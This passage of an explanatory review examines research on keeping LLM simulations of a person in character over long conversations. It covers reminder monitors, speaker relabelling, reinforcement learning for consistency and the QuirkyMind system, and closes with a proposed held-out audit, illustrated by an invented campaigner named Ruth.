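| Full description, fixed times | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description, after drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Instruction from the monitor, after drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

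Every kind of reminder slowed the drift without stopping it. The 87% figure covers only the period after turn 8, when reminders could first take effect. Over the whole conversation, students with a monitor still lost 7.7 points, compared with 19.9 without reminders. Most of the 7.7-point loss seems to have occurred before the first instruction, so starting earlier might help.

Waiting for drift made no clear difference overall. It didn't save reminders either, because the ratings crossed the threshold so often that the typical conversation received four or five of the standard texts instead of three. The effect also wore off quickly. With fixed times, ratings fell by about five points on average between checks when there was no reminder, and hardly changed when there was one. (The intervals without a reminder include the steep early fall, which exaggerates the contrast.)

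The monitor's advantage is hard to interpret because the monitor had more information than the standard reminders contained and targeted the same 18 symptoms that determined the final score. The student may have shown those symptoms on cue without becoming more like the character in other ways. The monitor's target was also based on the model's own behaviour in the first four turns, so if Ruth's model started out only mildly opposed to wind farms, a monitor like this would keep it mildly opposed.

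The trial measured ADHD behaviour, not opinions. Ruth's objection matters in fewer conversations than restlessness, which can show in almost any. The friend also never argued with the student, so the trial doesn't show whether reminders would help against a persuasive developer. A monitor for Ruth would need a list of her views and information about when she would raise them, or the model might complain about peat in letters about the car park.

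### Keeping the speakers apart

Some drift may come from how the software presents the conversation. Chat models normally receive a history that labels each message as the user's or the assistant's. When two models talk to each other, each is the assistant from its own side and the user from the other's, so a shared history can make it unclear who said what.

Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, stored each message with its speaker's identity. Before each reply, the software relabelled the history for the model about to speak, marking its own messages "self" and the other speaker's "partner". They compared this with the usual format in conversations of up to 20 messages, using 50 invented people seeking advice or support.

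Before and during the conversations, the researchers asked each persona about its concerns, emotions and motivation. They measured the change in its answers by comparing their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Relabelling reliably reduced the change in eight of nine comparisons, though the reductions were small to moderate. It had a much larger effect on role confusion, in which a speaker takes on its partner's role. Human readers found role confusion in 9% to 82% of conversations with the usual format, depending on which models were talking, and in none with relabelling.

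This would be an easy improvement for Ruth's model when it negotiates with other models. But it addresses confusion about who is speaking, and a model can concede an argument without being confused about that. Embeddings are also a crude test of opinions, because "I oppose the wind farm" and "I support the wind farm" are similar sentences with opposite meanings.

### Training a model to stay in character

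Fine-tuning on messages that share a stance can change the view a simulated person ends up with, and training on human debates reduces excessive agreement. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) instead used reinforcement learning to reward a model directly for staying in character. In this method, a model produces responses, receives scores for them, and becomes more likely to produce the kinds that score well.

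Researchers trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to play a chat partner with a life story, a student with a preferred way of learning, and a patient in counselling. They included patients partly because simulated patients with depression often become cheerful after a few kind words. Ruth's objections could disappear in much the same way during a friendly correspondence.

A larger Llama model read each line and judged whether it fitted the character's description. The reward came from these judgments, and the score for a whole conversation was

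consistency = lines that fit the description / all lines

The model received the whole conversation so far before producing each line, so the training could reward staying in character late in a long exchange. Abdulhai and colleagues compared the trained model with the untrained model and with models trained by two other methods. One was supervised training, in which the model learned to imitate existing conversations. The other added training on lines labelled as desirable or undesirable after the supervised training.

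| Role | Untrained | Supervised | Labelled lines | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat partner | 0.619 | 0.980 | 0.968 | 0.981 |
| Student | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.585 | 0.994 |
| Patient | 0.657 | 0.561 | 0.339 | 0.904 |

Abdulhai and colleagues report that their method cut inconsistency by over 55%. This figure seems to come from the chat partner's consistency, which rose by 58.5%. The share of inconsistent lines fell by 95% for the chat partner, 97% for the student and 72% for the patient, all larger drops than the reported 55%.

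Reinforcement learning was clearly better than supervised training for the student and the patient, whose conversation partners were trying to teach or help them, but only slightly better for the chat partner. The student and patient roles may be more relevant to Ruth's model, which will often face people who want to change its position. Even after training, the patient's consistency was lower in conversations of 60 lines (0.877) than in those of 10 (0.953). The test covered only ten personas per role and used the same score that the training had rewarded.

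The judge could also be too literal. One patient was described as having severe imposter syndrome and attributing his successes to luck. When he told the therapist that one wrong move would bring everything crashing down, the judge marked the line as inconsistent, although that fear is typical of the condition. Training on judgments like this could teach a model to recite its description. A model of Ruth might then repeat that roads drain bogs and never express her doubts and side interests.

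### A system built for incongruous views

*Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* presents QuirkyMind, a system meant for people like Ruth, whose views don't all fit together. The researchers tested it on real answers from the American Trends Panel, a US survey. In about 61% of cases, the respondent's view differed from the most common one in their group.

QuirkyMind represents a person using both the text of the backstory and question, which preserves exact wording, and a summary of that text as 384 numbers, which stays fairly stable when the wording changes. A small network converts the summary into 32 artificial "words" that the language model receives along with the real ones.

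Training then alternates between two goals. The first is to bring the model's internal state closer to the person's real answer than to the other options. For each option, the system calculates a similarity score s, and training reduces

loss = −log( exp(s of the real answer) / sum of exp(s) over all options )

Suppose Ruth's real answer, "oppose", has a score of 5 and "support" has a score of 7. The fraction inside the logarithm is about 0.12 and the loss is about 2.1. If training reverses the two scores, the fraction rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to about 0.13. The second goal is to make the model write the right answer, because an internal state close to "oppose" doesn't guarantee that the model will write "oppose". A last stage adapts the model to the task with a light form of fine-tuning.

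The researchers tested the system on people whose answers weren't in its training data. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with Llama 3.1 8B as the underlying model.

| Topic | Prompt only | Fine-tuning only | QuirkyMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social issues | 25.8 | 30.3 | 33.9 |
| Science | 31.4 | 31.5 | 33.1 |
| Religion | 19.2 | 14.8 | 18.5 |
| Politics | 13.8 | 13.8 | 48.4 |
| Methodology | 27.4 | 28.8 | 49.1 |
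| Journalism | 24.5 | 19.3 | 40.0 |
| Global issues | 59.4 | 60.3 | 62.1 |
| Average | 28.8 | 28.4 | 40.7 |

Accuracy fell slightly on religion and rose by less than three points on science and global issues. With Qwen 2.5 as the underlying model, accuracy rose on religion but fell from 49.1% to 44.1% on methodology.

The large gain in politics may have little to do with capturing individuals' views. With a prompt alone, all three underlying models scored exactly 13.8%. With QuirkyMind, Mistral scored 47.2%. In a simpler version of the system, Llama and Qwen both averaged 30.5%, with a spread that matches one run at 13.8% and another at 47.2%. Different models would be unlikely to get identical scores if they were answering separately for each person. More likely, they gave everybody the same answer, and training sometimes switched them from a rare answer to a common one. The study doesn't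 include a comparison with always choosing the most common answer, which would settle this.

The Llama figures also conflict. On politics, Llama with QuirkyMind scored 17.9% for typical views and 12.3% for incongruous ones, exactly the same as with a prompt alone. These scores can't both be right if its overall politics score is 48.4%. If they are correct, Llama's average across topics is about 36%, not 40.7%.

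Mistral's figures are consistent with each other, so they are a better guide to results on incongruous views. Its accuracy on these views rose from 26.8% to 38.2%, nearly as large a gain as on typical views. With politics excluded, the gain was still about eight points. This is encouraging, although the system still got more than six in ten answers on incongruous views wrong.

### When consistency rewards a caricature

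Suppose Ruth's model always portrays her as opposing every form of renewable energy, whoever is writing to it. It would get an excellent consistency score, even though Ruth has solar panels on her roof and doesn't object to wind farms at sea, where there is no peat to drain.

*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a score can mislead. The researchers asked simulated people to describe their own personalities, then compared the descriptions with how the same simulated people behaved in two other tests. Models were generally more consistent when given a written profile of a chatbot user than when given the user's original messages. With one model, the correlation between self-description and behaviour rose from 0.74 to 0.88. They point out that the profile may have made scattered information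 easier to use, or it may have dropped individual details and left a simpler person who is easier to play.

They also tested models of 75 fictional characters and public figures, using personality ratings from members of a website. When models received only samples of a character's dialogue, their behaviour correlated at about 0.74 with their self-descriptions but only about 0.5 with the ratings. Imprecision in the ratings accounts for some of the gap, but a model's behaviour can still match its self-description much better than it matches other people's view of the person.

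A model that has drifted from its role can look more consistent over time. In Abdulhai and colleagues' longer conversations, two untrained models matched their descriptions less and less, but they also contradicted their own earlier lines less often. This is probably because a model's lines tend to agree with each other once it has left its role.

On a set of 400 simpler personas, QuirkyMind made the personas more distinct from one another than ordinary fine-tuning did (0.989 against 0.931), but it also scored higher for exaggerating stereotypes (0.862 against 0.725). Ruth's model could therefore become easier to tell apart from other people's models by exaggerating the stereotype of a peat campaigner.

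*Beyond Recall* (2026) argues that predicting what a person would do in a new situation is a better test of a model than PersonaGym, which tests whether models keep up a described persona. A model can keep the right voice throughout and still fail to anticipate the person's decisions.

### When a fixed record blocks a change of mind

Suppose Ruth reads a new safety study, comes to trust the vaccine, and mentions this in a letter. Her model then begins to give the new answer. A monitor that compares the model with January's record would treat the change as drift and write an instruction to restore her distrust. Mixing her original answers into every update, which in theory limits erosion, would also pull the model back to a view she no longer holds.

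Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may penalise justified changes of this kind. QuirkyMind tested only fixed backstories. Activation capping wouldn't help either, since it pulls a model toward its default.

One solution is to keep successive versions of the record. *Emergi-PersonaOS* (2026) rates a character's replies against a particular version of the persona and its current state, and gives lower scores to replies that use information from the character's future. For Ruth, the builder could mark the old vaccine answer as out of date without deleting it. The new version would have to come from Ruth, because if the software based it on her model's letters, it would record the model's loss of her views as a change in what she believes.

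### A proposed audit for Ruth

The audit described here is a proposal assembled from the methods of these studies and earlier ones. Nobody has tried it as a whole.

Before the builder starts, Ruth answers about 60 questions on a scale from 1 to 7, then answers them again a few weeks later to allow for noise. An auditor picks 20 questions where both of her answers are far from those of the underlying model or of a typical environmentalist. For comparison, the auditor adds 20 questions where her views are ordinary, and also includes some that would expose a caricature, such as questions about offshore wind farms and other vaccines.

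These questions and answers are held out, meaning they never enter the model's prompt, training data or memory, and no monitor uses them. Ruth's letters can still discuss the same subjects, because the model can't keep her views without some evidence of them.

The auditor tests the model on its first day, then after every hundred letters and whenever the builder replaces the underlying model. The first test measures the starting deficit. The auditor runs each test on a temporary copy of the model, as in Luz de Araujo and colleagues' experiment, and repeats every question to measure how much the answers ordinarily vary.

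The auditor also gives the model tasks that depend on Ruth's views without naming them. Zhang and colleagues used both multiple-choice situations with fixed scores and open answers that another model rated. For Ruth, a multiple-choice task could be choosing between three investments for the trust, and an open task could be replying to a friendly letter from a developer. *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior* (2025) scores long answers in small units instead of as a whole. With this scoring, a sentence that gives in on the wind farm would stand out even in a letter that otherwise sounds exactly like Ruth.

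Every three months, Ruth answers the questions again and does some of the tasks herself, without seeing what her model produced. A no-persona baseline receives the same incoming letters and takes the same tests. In the invented results used here to illustrate the comparison, high numbers mean opposition or distrust.

| View | Ruth, January and June | Her model, January and June | Baseline, January and June | Interpretation |
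|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind farm on the bog | 7, 7 | 6, 4 | 2, 2 | Starting deficit, then erosion |
| The vaccine she distrusted | 6, 2 | 5, 5 | 1, 1 | Out of date |
| Other vaccines | 1, 1 | 1, 5 | 1, 1 | Caricature |

For a view that Ruth still holds, the auditor can calculate how much of its distance from the default the model has kept:

share kept = (model − baseline) / (Ruth − baseline)

The share for the wind farm falls from 4/5 in January to 2/5 in June. The formula doesn't work when Ruth's answer is close to the baseline, as it is for other vaccines, so in those cases the auditor should compare the model's answer directly with hers. If the model's answer on the wind farm had stayed at 6 and only its choice of investments had changed, the problem would be loss of expression.

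Small shifts are easier to detect when the auditor looks at all 20 unusual views together. If each view were equally likely to move toward the baseline or away from it, at least 17 of the 20 would move toward it only about 0.13% of the time. That figure is too low because it treats the views as independent, and a change in one environmental view may bring others with it. Comparing the unusual views with the 20 ordinary ones shows whether all the views are moving or mainly the unusual ones.

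Ruth may remember her earlier answers and repeat them out of habit, so the auditor should vary the wording of the questions. An audit of one person also can't show which remedy works best. To find that out, researchers would need to build models of many people with unusual convictions and assign the remedies at random. If a builder uses the audit results to correct a model, the next audit needs new questions. Otherwise it would have the same weakness as the reminder trial, in which the monitor worked from the same items that were used for scoring.
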